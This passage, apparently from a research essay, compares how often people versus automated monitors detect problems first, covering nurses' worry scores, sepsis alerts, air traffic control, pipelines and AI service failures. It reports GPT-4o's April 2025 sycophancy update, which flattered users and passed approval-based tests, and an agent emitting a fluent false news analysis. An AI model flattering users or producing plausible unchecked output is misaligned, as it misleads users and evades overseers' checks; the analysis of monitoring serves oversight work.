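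The researchers collected 93% of the expected forms, covering 31,159 patient-shifts and 3,185 patients. They counted a rating of 3 or 4 as a suspected deterioration, along with any rating of 2 for which the nurse asked a clinician to come to the bedside. There were 492 of these, about one in every 63 patient-shifts. Three reviewers who did not know the nurse's rating then examined the records of each case. The researchers told them that the set included control cases, so that they would not assume every case was real. At least two reviewers agreed in 380 cases (77%) that the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a physician's bedside assessment.

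The 77% is the share of flags that were real. The other 112 cases imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% of patient-shifts, which is very low. The hit rate is unknown because the reviewers looked only at patients whom a nurse had flagged. If a nurse missed a deterioration and the patient recovered without an emergency call or a transfer, the study would not have recorded it.

Reviewers confirmed 68% of the suspected deteriorations flagged by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those flagged by more experienced nurses. Romero-Brufau and colleagues call this a difference in accuracy, but new nurses may be just as able to tell sick patients from stable ones and ask for help on weaker evidence, which is arguably what a hospital would want them to do. Telling these explanations apart would require each group's hit rate, the share of actual deteriorations it flagged, which is missing.

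The researchers also checked how well worry predicted a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They report likelihood ratios, which show how many times more often a rating occurs before a transfer than when no transfer follows. The ratio was 17.8 for a rating of 3 or 4 and 40.4 for a rating of 4 alone. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives the higher figure for ratings of 3 or more.) On an average day, 0.15% of patients went to intensive care. The risk was 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a 4. Even at the highest level of worry, about 94 in 100 patients did not go to intensive care within 24 hours, though many of them will have been ill enough to need treatment on the ward.

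The area under the curve for these transfers was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on how Romero-Brufau and colleagues grouped the ratings. They note that this is better than most published early warning scores, but those results come from other hospitals and other patients, and they did not compute a score for their own patients. Nurses also knew the vital signs when they gave their ratings. A nurse could have matched MEWS just by adding up MEWS points, so the study can't show how much the nurses added by looking at the patient.

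Worry can also cause the outcome it predicts. A worried nurse calls a clinician, who may order a transfer that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. For calls to the rapid response team, the prediction is nearly circular, because the worried nurse may be the one who calls. After a rating of 4, such a call followed within 24 hours in 63% of cases. The bias can also run the other way, since a nurse's early call may lead to successful treatment on the ward and so prevent the transfer that would have confirmed the worry. The reviewers' judgement is better evidence because it didn't depend on where the patient ended up, although they read records that the nurses had partly written.

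The study also doesn't report how long before a transfer the nurses recorded their worry. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the transfer came within 24 hours, so a worry recorded ten minutes beforehand counted as much as one recorded the previous evening.

Unusually, the study measures whether a clinician came. The table covers the times when a nurse's worry rose during a shift. The clinician was usually a resident doctor, a physician assistant or a nurse practitioner.

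| Worry rose to | Number of times | Nurse called a clinician | Clinician came to the bedside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,025 | 93% | 29% |
| 3 | 313 | 97% | 38% |
| 4 | 92 | 98% | 43% |

Nurses almost always reported their worry, but even at the highest level of worry, most calls did not bring a clinician to the bedside. Some clinicians will have given adequate instructions by phone. But the clinicians knew nothing about the rating scale, so they could not easily tell a 4 from a 2 except by how the nurse sounded.

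### Reading worry from nurses' records

Nurses who are worried about a patient take vital signs more often than the rules require, comment on readings and write extra notes, but other staff rarely look at these entries. Rossetti, Knaplund and their colleagues built software that uses the entries to estimate nurses' worry. They called it CONCERN, for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses).

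The version they described in 2021 considers, among other things, how often a nurse measured or commented on each vital sign, and whether this happened at a usual time of day. It also searches nursing notes for 21 topics, such as pain or a general concern, and takes account of the date, the hour and how long the patient has been in hospital. The software ignores the vital sign values themselves, so a blood pressure check at three in the morning counts the same whatever the reading.

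The supplement to the published trial, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024), gives two examples of what the software detects. In one, a nurse checks a patient every two hours although the unit's policy requires a check only every six. In the other, a nurse withholds a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is around 60 instead of the usual 90 or so. A heart rate of 60 is normal for most people, so a score with fixed limits would not flag it. Every hour, the software analyzes the past 24 hours of entries and displays a green, yellow or red icon next to the patient's name, visible to nurses, doctors and other prescribers.

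CONCERN is an automated monitor, but most of its evidence is human behaviour. If a nurse hasn't noticed anything, the software usually has nothing to count, so it can hardly detect a problem before the nurse does, only before colleagues whom the nurse hasn't yet told or convinced. The behaviour it counts is also ambiguous. A nurse may check a patient every two hours because a doctor asked for it, in which case the software is detecting the doctor's worry.

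### The CONCERN trial

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested the software in four hospitals in the northeastern United States. The results below are from the 2024 preprint; *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 74 units, half to show the icon and half to carry on as usual. Randomising whole units makes sense because a team that sees the icon for one patient might treat its other patients differently. Each of the two hospital groups took part for a year, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

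In the units with the icon, 181 patients died, compared with 265 in the others. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This comparison slightly overstates the icon's benefit, because the group without it happened to have 12 intensive care units, where more patients die, and the group with it had 9. After adjusting for this and for patients' age, illnesses and other characteristics, the researchers found a 35.6% lower risk of death in the units with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%).

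Patients in units with the icon also had shorter stays. The preprint gives the reduction as 11.2%, but its adjusted ratio of 0.914 and its average stays of 157.9 hours with the icon and 172.7 hours without it both imply 8.6%. The risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was 7.5% lower. Cardiac arrests and readmissions showed no clear difference.

Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, with 505 in the units that had the icon and 377 in the others. Rossetti and colleagues think this helped, because patients who reach intensive care early tend to do better. But the extra transfers also make the result for deaths harder to interpret. According to the preprint, a death counted only if it was the first bad event of the stay, so a patient who died after an unplanned transfer counted as a transfer. Some of the apparent reduction in deaths could therefore come from patients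 who still died, but after a transfer. This probably doesn't explain most of the reduction, because the icon was associated with roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers after adjustment, and almost all of the extra transferred patients would have had to die to account for the whole difference.

In half of the trial's units, the rest of the team could see a summary of the nurses' worry. The trial compared these units with the others and did not compare nurses with a score. Nurses in both groups presumably worried about the same kinds of patients and recorded the same kinds of entries. If the icon saved lives, it probably did so by getting people to act on what nurses had already noticed, which fits the low share of bedside visits at the Mayo Clinic.

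An older trial points the same way. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), software monitored patients on general wards, and 10.4% of those with an alert died, compared with 1.2% of those without. Sending the alerts to a nurse, however, did not change deaths or transfers to intensive care. The nurses may have already known which patients were in trouble and needed a doctor to come. The two trials differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but the 2013 result shows that an accurate alarm can reach a person without improving these outcomes.

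### Where the "42 hours earlier" comes from

Reports of the trial often include a lead time that the trial didn't measure. In *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Columbia University Irving Medical Center announced that the trial had found that CONCERN detected deterioration "nearly two days earlier than traditional methods". That figure comes from the 2021 paper by Rossetti and colleagues, who used old hospital records to compare CONCERN with MEWS and a similar score, NEWS.

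For each time interval, they calculated a likelihood ratio, as in the Worry Factor study, to measure how strongly each score's top level predicted a bad event that many hours later, such as a death, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer. A red CONCERN icon was about as informative about an event 48 hours away as a high MEWS or NEWS was about an event 6 hours away.

The researchers did not compare when each alarm first went off for the same patient, so the 42-hour difference isn't a lead time. Two alarms could go off at the same moment in every patient and still differ by 42 hours on this measure if one of them also went off for many patients who were fine. The researchers used each score's usual cut-off for high risk and did not match the false-alarm rates, so a stricter cut-off for red could explain part of the gap. The figure also may not apply to the software in the trial, because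 the model is version 2.0 in the 2021 paper and version 1.5 in the trial's supplement.

### Adding the vital signs back in

Because CONCERN leaves out the readings and MEWS leaves out the nurse's behaviour, an obvious step is to combine them. Wan and colleagues did this in May 2026 with the records of 63,285 patients from intensive care units at 208 American hospitals. About 5% of the patients died or had a cardiac arrest. They tried to predict these events 12 hours in advance from MEWS readings, the number of observations that nurses had recorded over the previous 24 hours, or both. The F-measure in the last column combines the other two columns and is high only if both are high.

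| Evidence | Hit rate | Share of flags that are real | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 24% | 12% | 0.16 |
| Number of nurses' observations | 23% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 |

Knowing only how often nurses had checked a patient was at least as useful as knowing the MEWS score. The area under the curve was 0.67 for each and 0.71 for the two together, so the nurses' behaviour and the readings must each contain some information that the other lacks. Staff using the combined model would have had about three false alarms for every real one, compared with about seven for MEWS alone.

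The comparison somewhat favors the other two models, because Wan and colleagues fitted them to the study's data but used MEWS with its standard points. Even the best of the three missed 72% of the patients who died or had a cardiac arrest. The researchers also fixed the prediction at 12 hours before the event, so they couldn't tell which kind of evidence would have raised an alarm first. Nurses in intensive care check every patient often, so the results may not apply to ordinary wards.

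### When the software alerts before clinicians act

The best evidence that software can detect a problem before people do comes from sepsis. Every hour of delay in treatment matters, and the warning signs are spread across many laboratory results and vital signs that may not be seen together by any one person. Epic Systems, which makes the electronic records that many American hospitals use, sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.

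The first version was often late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the alert's median lead over the onset of sepsis was 0 minutes across 145,885 visits to two emergency departments. The alert caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

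Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that one weakness of that version was its use of antibiotic orders as evidence. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. If the risk score rises afterwards, the software looks accurate, but the rise only reflects the doctor's suspicion. CONCERN also depends on human judgement, but its designers intended that, whereas in the sepsis model the dependence makes the alarm useless to the person who receives it.

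The second version of Epic's sepsis software does better. Wong and colleagues studied it across 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, setting the alarm threshold in each system so that the software caught 60% of sepsis cases. They compared the time of its alarms with the time clinicians first acted on a possible case by ordering antibiotics, a bacterial culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood in severe illness. In the cases the software caught before clinicians acted, its median lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the health systems.

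Those hours measure the software's lead over a doctor's order for a test. A nurse may have been worried about the patient well before that, but nobody recorded when. The researchers also discarded risk scores from after the clinicians had acted, so the medians cover only the cases in which the software was first and can't show how often that happened. They had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis patients, depending on the health system, because these patients met the definition of sepsis within their first hour and before a blood count was available. Clinicians probably recognised many of them almost at once. The alerts were also live, so some doctors may have ordered the tests because of them, which would count a shared detection as a lead for the software.

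This came with many false alarms, as only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, staff would have had to investigate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. The reviewers at the Mayo Clinic confirmed 77% of nurses' suspicions, but they were judging whether a patient was deteriorating for any reason, which is easier to identify correctly than one particular diagnosis.

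Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version for almost six months in the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores, so that alerts could not influence the results. At a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, the median lead was 3.4 hours. The software also flagged 19% of the visits without sepsis, and about one in nine flagged visits was a real case.

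They then applied a test proposed by Kamran and colleagues, which uses only the risk scores from before clinicians started to act. Under the definition of sepsis on which Epic's model was trained, accuracy didn't fall when the researchers dropped everything after the first order for cultures or antibiotics. When they dropped everything after the first lactate order, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Much of the model's apparent skill in these patients may therefore have come from scores produced after someone was concerned enough to order a lactate test. The fall is only a rough measure of this, because the share of flags that were correct also rose, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed too.

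The definition of sepsis also limits what these comparisons can show. In both studies, a patient counted as a case only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the software flagged an infection that no clinician suspected, the researchers would have recorded a false alarm. They could find cases the software caught hours before clinicians did, but not cases clinicians missed altogether.

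## Who acts first in air traffic control, intensive care and pipelines

Air traffic controllers usually act before the alarm. Researchers can time both in the same event because control centres log when an alarm goes off and record what controllers tell pilots over the radio. The main studies of nurses' worry did not make this comparison. Records from operating theatres, intensive care units and pipelines show only who or what detected a problem first. Monitors are first more often in anaesthesia than in intensive care, and the first person to find a pipeline leak is often a member of the public.

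### How software predicts a conflict

Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and a conflict alert warns them when two aircraft are about to come closer than that. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, describe the calculation used in the United States. The software projects each aircraft's position forward, up to a fixed look-ahead time, and raises an alert if

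d(t) ≤ D for any t up to T

where d(t) is the projected distance between the aircraft after time t, D is the minimum distance and T is the look-ahead time. A similar program warns of aircraft that are about to fly too low.

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at a combined speed of 900 knots and must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. Software that predicts their positions 75 seconds ahead would give an alert when they are about 24 nautical miles apart. A controller who compared their routes five minutes before they would come too close could see the conflict when they are 80 nautical miles apart.

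A longer look-ahead time would give earlier alerts but also more false ones, because aircraft often turn before they reach the point of conflict. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe two aircraft heading for the same point, with one due to turn in 12 seconds. The software raises an alert because it doesn't use the flight plan, but the controller may already know about the turn. A shorter look-ahead time would avoid this false alert but leave less time to act on a real conflict. Designers intend the alert for conflicts that a controller has overlooked, so a controller who is planning ahead would notice a conflict before the alert.

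### Controllers' lead over the alert

The US Federal Aviation Administration asked for the study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. Accident investigators had also identified 11 accidents in which controllers missed an alert or didn't act on it properly.

Allendoerfer and colleagues collected alert logs and radio recordings, mostly from the sectors and hours with the most alerts. They matched recordings to 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings, and examined what controllers said in the five minutes before and after each one. They counted as a response any message that dealt with the situation, such as an instruction to turn or climb, or a traffic advisory, which tells a pilot where another aircraft is.

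Controllers issued advisories for about half of the conflict alerts. Of the 394 aircraft that received these advisories, 67% received one before the alert. These early advisories came a median of 95 seconds before the alert, measured from when the controller spoke.

When controllers' first response came after the alert, the median delay was surprisingly long, at 78 seconds for an advisory and 88 seconds for most instructions. Some of these controllers had probably seen the conflict already and were waiting to find out whether it would resolve itself.

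The 67% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the alert never goes off if a controller separates two aircraft early enough, so the sample leaves out the cases in which controllers had their longest leads. It could be too high because controllers give advisories routinely. About 91% of the aircraft that received a response got an advisory or a more urgent spoken warning, but only 32% got an instruction. Of the 125 aircraft that got an instruction, only 18 got one clearly about the conflict. The others may have received an ordinary instruction that happened to solve the problem. The researchers also didn't count advisories about aircraft that never triggered an alert, so the controllers' false-alarm rate is unknown.

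For low-altitude warnings, 68% of the 56 aircraft that received an advisory got it before the alert, but the timing is less certain. Half of these early advisories came less than eight seconds before the alert. Some recordings had no time code, so the researchers had to assume that they started exactly when requested, and an error of a few seconds could mean that some of these advisories came after the alert.

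None of the alerts in the study led to an operational error, the official term for letting aircraft get too close. The results therefore describe ordinary traffic, in which someone dealt with the problem or it went away. They can't show whether the controller or the alert comes first when a conflict ends in an accident. The 11 accident investigations show that controllers who usually act early sometimes fail to respond at all.

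### False alerts and redundant ones

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. The higher figure is for en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. It combines the 62% of alerts that controllers didn't respond to with the roughly 25% that came after controllers had already acted. This method counts an alert about a real conflict as useless if the controller already knew about the conflict. It is a reasonable measure of how often alerts interrupt controllers unnecessarily, but it understates the software's accuracy.

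*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks to separate true alerts from false ones. Of 495 alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. A conference paper from the same year, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), puts the false alert rate at 47% of 497 alerts. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert, which is consistent with the radio recordings.

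The two research groups disagreed about how much harm false alerts do. Allendoerfer and colleagues expected controllers to become less responsive to real alerts, as people have in other fields, and wanted the aviation authority to make reducing unnecessary alerts a top priority. Wickens and colleagues tested this and found that centres with more false alerts also had more alerts without a response. But they found no evidence that controllers there ignored more true alerts or responded to them later, and concluded that the software needed no substantial change. Wickens and colleagues have the more direct evidence, at least for en-route traffic. Controllers have less reason to depend on an alert when they have usually dealt with the conflict before it.

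Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers relied more on the alerts when the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to visualise. Whether controllers can act first therefore depends partly on whether they can picture the conflict.

Air traffic controllers who act before a conflict alert may be responding to an earlier alarm from a different program. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in West African airspace, almost all of them false. Controllers there used other tools to anticipate conflicts, including one that compares flight plans and others that check whether aircraft are keeping to their assigned routes and altitudes.

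### Anaesthesia and intensive care

The Australian Incident Monitoring Study collected reports from hospital staff about incidents in anaesthesia and later in intensive care. Researchers analysed the first 2,000 anaesthesia reports and judged 1,256 relevant to which monitors work best. A monitor detected the incident first in 52% of these. The most effective were the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. The researchers estimated that the two together could in theory have detected 88% of the relevant incidents.

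Monitors were first in about 650 incidents, which is just over half of the relevant reports but only a third of all 2,000.

Monitors detected a much smaller share of incidents in intensive care. *The Australian Incident Monitoring Study in Intensive Care* (Beckmann, Baldwin and colleagues, 1996) analysed 536 reports from seven units. Staff could choose more than one method of detection on the form, and they chose a monitor in 8% of reports. Nurses detected 83% of the incidents and doctors 15%. Most often, someone found the problem by looking at the patient, the equipment or the chart.

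Bedside monitors don't check for many of these types of incident. Drugs and other treatments accounted for 28% of all the incidents, and unit management for another 9%. A heart monitor can't show that a nurse has given the wrong drug until the drug affects the heart, if it ever does.

Staff also often detected incidents late. They found 29% within five minutes of the estimated start, but took more than an hour to find 45%, and over a day to find some. Routine checks led to 56% of the discoveries, so detection time probably depended partly on when the next check was due. Nursing staff had also set off 58% of the incidents, so some detections must have been nurses finding their own or a colleague's mistake.

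The intensive care records probably undercount the monitors' successes. Reporting was voluntary, and Beckmann and colleagues thought staff were more likely to report unusual or dangerous events than mundane ones. If an alarm sounds because a patient's oxygen is low and a nurse corrects it within seconds, the nurse may not consider it an incident. Two of the seven units also supplied 63% of the incidents, so the 8% may largely reflect how those two units worked. Like the other incident records, the reports include no false-alarm rate for staff or monitors.

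### Pipelines

American pipeline companies must report serious leaks to the federal regulator and state on the form who or what identified each leak first. Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012) analysed the reports from January 2010 to early July 2012 in *Leak Detection Study*. The control-room software included systems that display pressures and flows along the line, and dedicated leak detection programs. Some of these programs simply compare the volume that enters a pipeline with the volume that leaves it (Hernandez, 2025, *Leak Detection & Computational Pipeline Monitoring (CPM)*).

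The table shows how many leaks each group identified first. The figures for liquid pipelines, which carry products such as crude oil and petrol, cover leaks along the route and exclude 32 reports that didn't answer the question. The largest liquid leaks are those over about 29,000 gallons from the pipe itself, and the first column of figures also includes them. Transmission lines carry gas over long distances, and distribution lines deliver it to customers.

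| First to identify the leak | Liquid pipelines | Largest liquid leaks | Gas transmission | Gas distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room software | 23 (14%) | 11 (39%) | 21 (15%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Control-room operator | 10 (6%) | 2 (7%) | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Other staff, contractors and patrols | 52 (32%) | 7 (25%) | 52 (37%) | 54 (20%) |
| Public and emergency responders | 59 (36%) | 8 (29%) | 42 (30%) | 176 (64%) |
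| Whoever caused the damage | 11 (7%) | 0 | 15 (11%) | 32 (12%) |
| Other, including pressure tests | 10 (6%) | 0 | 10 (7%) | 13 (5%) |
| Total | 165 | 28 | 141 | 276 |

People away from the control room were usually the first to detect a leak, but the software did much better on large leaks. It was first in 39% of the largest liquid leaks, compared with 9% of the rest. The way Shaw and colleagues sorted leaks by size is unlikely to explain this difference, because less liquid escapes when the software catches a leak early, which should make its successes look like small leaks.

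The limits of the instruments explain much of the difference. A program that compares volumes can't reliably detect a leak smaller than the error of its meters, and that error grows with the flow. Suppose a pipeline carries 100,000 barrels a day and the program can detect only losses above 1% of the flow. A leak just below that limit would release nearly 42,000 gallons a day without setting off an alarm, and would pass 1,000 gallons in 35 minutes. Half of the leaks from the pipe itself released about 1,000 gallons or less. Somebody walking past can see or smell even a small pool of oil.

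Many pipelines also lacked a dedicated leak detection program. Such a program was in place for only 87 of the 197 leaks along liquid pipelines. It was working during 86 of them and helped to detect 17. Shaw and colleagues write in their summary that the program identified those 17 leaks, but the detailed figures show only that it assisted. Regulators have since made leak detection compulsory on all liquid pipelines, and according to Hernandez, companies had until 1 October 2024 to add it to older ones. The software may well help to detect a larger share of leaks now.

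No one can calculate a lead time from the reports, because companies state when they identified the leak but not when it started or when the control room learned of it. The reporting rules also affect who appears to be first. Companies generally have to report a gas leak only if it kills or seriously injures someone, causes at least $50,000 of damage or releases a very large amount of gas. Emergency responders were first in 157 of the 276 distribution leaks, and some of them had probably come to a fire or an explosion. In those cases a person was first only because neither people nor monitors had detected the leak before it did harm.

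### Does working the process explain who is first?

One explanation is that people tend to be first when they are actively working a process and the alarm is designed to go off late. Instruments tend to be first when human senses can't detect the signal or events move fast.

Air traffic controllers can act before the alert because they give the instructions that aircraft follow, so they know about turns and climbs that the software can't predict. The alert also waits until a conflict is close. In anaesthesia, monitors can measure the carbon dioxide in a patient's breath, which nobody can see. The results for large pipeline leaks are roughly what one would expect if software is better at detecting fast events. At least 16 of the 28 leaks were ruptures or punctures, which can release a lot of liquid quickly and change the pressure in the line.

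Anaesthetists are as actively involved in the process as air traffic controllers are, yet monitors still detected the problem first in about half of the relevant incidents. Pipeline operators start pumps and open valves, but they were the first to detect only 10 of 165 liquid leaks. Even if operators had found every leak credited to the software by seeing an odd pressure on the screen, the control room would have been first in only 20% of cases, a smaller share than members of the public, who have no part in running a pipeline.

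Operating a process may even make people slower to accept an alarm. Shaw and colleagues found that in several of the larger leaks, procedures may have allowed control-room staff to ignore alarms or restart pumps, which made the leaks bigger. Starting a pump or closing a valve also changes the pressure, so an operator who has just done either can attribute the alarm to that action.

The information available to each side explains more of these results. Air traffic controllers know what a pilot is about to do, nurses know which drug the doctor ordered, and a passer-by can smell oil, while the monitors in these records mostly lacked that information. But pipeline operators learn about a distant leak mainly through the same instruments as the software, and an anaesthetist without a capnograph has less information than the machine. Working a process helps when it gives people information that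 the monitor doesn't have. We can't separate the effect of the work from the effect of the information using these records, because the air traffic controllers and nurses were doing the work and also had the extra information.

If early detection depends mostly on the information available, an overseer who watches an AI service only through the same error-rate chart as the automated monitor will seldom notice a failure first, much like a pipeline operator.

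## Failures of AI services that people noticed first

Customers of an AI service read its answers, while most of its monitors measure things like failed requests and response times. Customers and engineers therefore sometimes report a failure that no monitor has flagged. The best count of how often this happens comes from Microsoft's incident records.

### Incident reports at Microsoft

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* covers June 2020 to February 2024. The researchers collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services, such as the one that gives Microsoft's customers access to OpenAI's GPT models, and an equal number in other cloud services.

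| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents reported by monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| People's reports that were false alarms | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Monitors' reports that were false alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |

Monitors reported most incidents in both generative AI and other services, but the share reported by people was nearly three times as large in generative AI. People's reports were more likely to be correct than monitors' reports in generative AI, and slightly less likely in other services. This comparison uses the share of reports that were wrong, not the false-alarm rate as signal detection theory defines it.

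The study counts how many incidents people and monitors each reported, but doesn't compare how early they noticed them. It does show that monitors' reports are easier to act on. The alarm usually names the failing service and often links to a guide for fixing it. In generative AI, about 9% of monitors' reports went to the wrong team at first or needed a second team, compared with 14% of people's reports. Engineers also fixed incidents faster when monitors had found them. Some of that difference may be because people report the harder problems.

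The researchers attribute the large share of failures detected by people to immature monitoring. Nearly half of the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from existing ones. One monitor, for example, raised an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. A monitor like this can't detect a fluent wrong answer, because the call that returned it still counts as successful.

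Wrong answers can't explain most of the gap, though. Only 14.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers examined in detail involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a content filter that blocked harmless requests. Another 49.8% involved slow or unreliable service and 35.7% involved failed deployments, both of which conventional monitors can measure. If the mix was similar in the full set of incidents, people must have reported many failures that a better conventional monitor would have caught.

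If people noticed so many failures first because monitoring was unfinished, their share should have fallen since 2024 as companies completed their monitors, perhaps to about the 13.7% in other services. Invalid output is probably an exception, because the researchers considered the methods then available for detecting it, such as asking a model to judge its own answer, too expensive and not fully effective. But language models have since become much better at checking other models' output, so the 38.3% is best treated as a figure for the early years.

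### Silent failures in one personal agent

A person's advantage should be greatest in silent failures, in which every automated check passes. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 of them over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu built and used. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, such as collecting notes and sending a daily digest. It had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 further checks on how the system was set up. Wu estimates that a person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures. Typically, the person first noticed that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived.

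In one of these failures, a faulty character became a news story:

1. The assistant collected some text from the web that contained a malformed character, which cut short a request to a language model.
2. The server rejected the request and returned an error message.
3. A logging function printed the message in the same place as the program's results, so the next program stored it as if it were a summary of the user's notes.
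4. A language model then looked for common themes in the stored summaries. It found error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although the website of that name, where people share AI models, was having no such crisis.
5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Each program ran as written, so no test failed. The most important repair changed a single line to redirect log messages. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible" and counts four among the 22. People have trouble noticing them because the error is fluent text on a believable subject, and readers need to know something about the subject to doubt it. In another of the four, a broken weekly review sent leftover headings instead of its findings, and they looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

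The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest, the assistant had written a note into a file that controlled its own replies, and every reply reached the user blank until someone found the cause. In the longest, a backup failed because the operating system refused it access to a disk. The diagnostic tools had no access either, so they returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal, and nobody could have found the fault by reading digests.

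The 70% covers only failures that the automated checks had missed, so the tests could hardly have had any successes in this sample. If the tests had stopped 200 other faults in the same eight weeks, the reader would have caught about 15 of 222 failures, or 7%. Wu also studied only one system, and its owner, helped by an AI model, decided what counted as a silent failure and how each one came to light. The owner set aside half an hour a week just to read the output, which few users would do. The sample leaves out failures that were still silent when the study ended, as well as the owner's mistaken suspicions. The figure is good evidence for Wu's claim that a reader can do better than a large set of tests.

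A second result depends less on how the sample was chosen. For 15 of the incidents, Wu asked whether the checks on the system's setup could have caught the failure beforehand. They would have given a partial warning in two cases and a full warning in none, and in 12 cases nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again. So a person may have to notice a new kind of failure once, after which software can usually detect it. But someone has to test the new checks too. Wu found 67 that had passed every time for months without running any code.

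### The GPT-4o launch

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem before the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update went through. Automated evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style.

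This looks like tacit perception, since the testers had noticed a real problem but couldn't say what it was. The launch process included no evaluation of sycophancy that might have identified it. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and the testers' vague feeling that something was wrong, and it went ahead with the launch.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began to restore the old version on Monday. The testers therefore noticed the problem at least three days before OpenAI recognized it. Their lead over an automated monitor can't be calculated exactly, because OpenAI describes no monitor that raised an alarm.

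The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied on users' ratings and preferences. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, so the test was likely to miss this fault.

On the day OpenAI published its account, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its testers' vibe checks (Willison, 2025). That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and it hasn't said how often testers thought a harmless update felt off.

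However, concerns from a tester who is often wrong can still justify a short delay. OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what had bothered the testers, which would have done little harm compared with releasing a faulty model to everyone. Cancelling the update would have needed stronger evidence. The company has since said it will let such qualitative signals block a launch.

### Complaints about Claude and Codex

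AI companies publish most of their postmortems, or detailed accounts of failures, after customers have complained in public. They have little reason to write about a fault that a monitor caught within minutes. Postmortems can therefore help explain why people noticed particular failures first, but they can't show how often this happens.

Customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began complaining of worse answers in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It found three faults. The first, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but an unrelated change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one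 hour on 31 August. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still reach the right answer on a test question. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The complaints were also confusing, because each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's change.

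The earliest complaints may not have been about these faults. People complain about every model, and Anthropic found the first reports hard to tell from normal variation, so some may have come from users who got bad answers by chance. At least one fault was also easy for software to catch. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, which would presumably flag Thai in an English answer long before a customer reported it.

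Complaints rose again the following spring, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes, and who noticed first was different for each.

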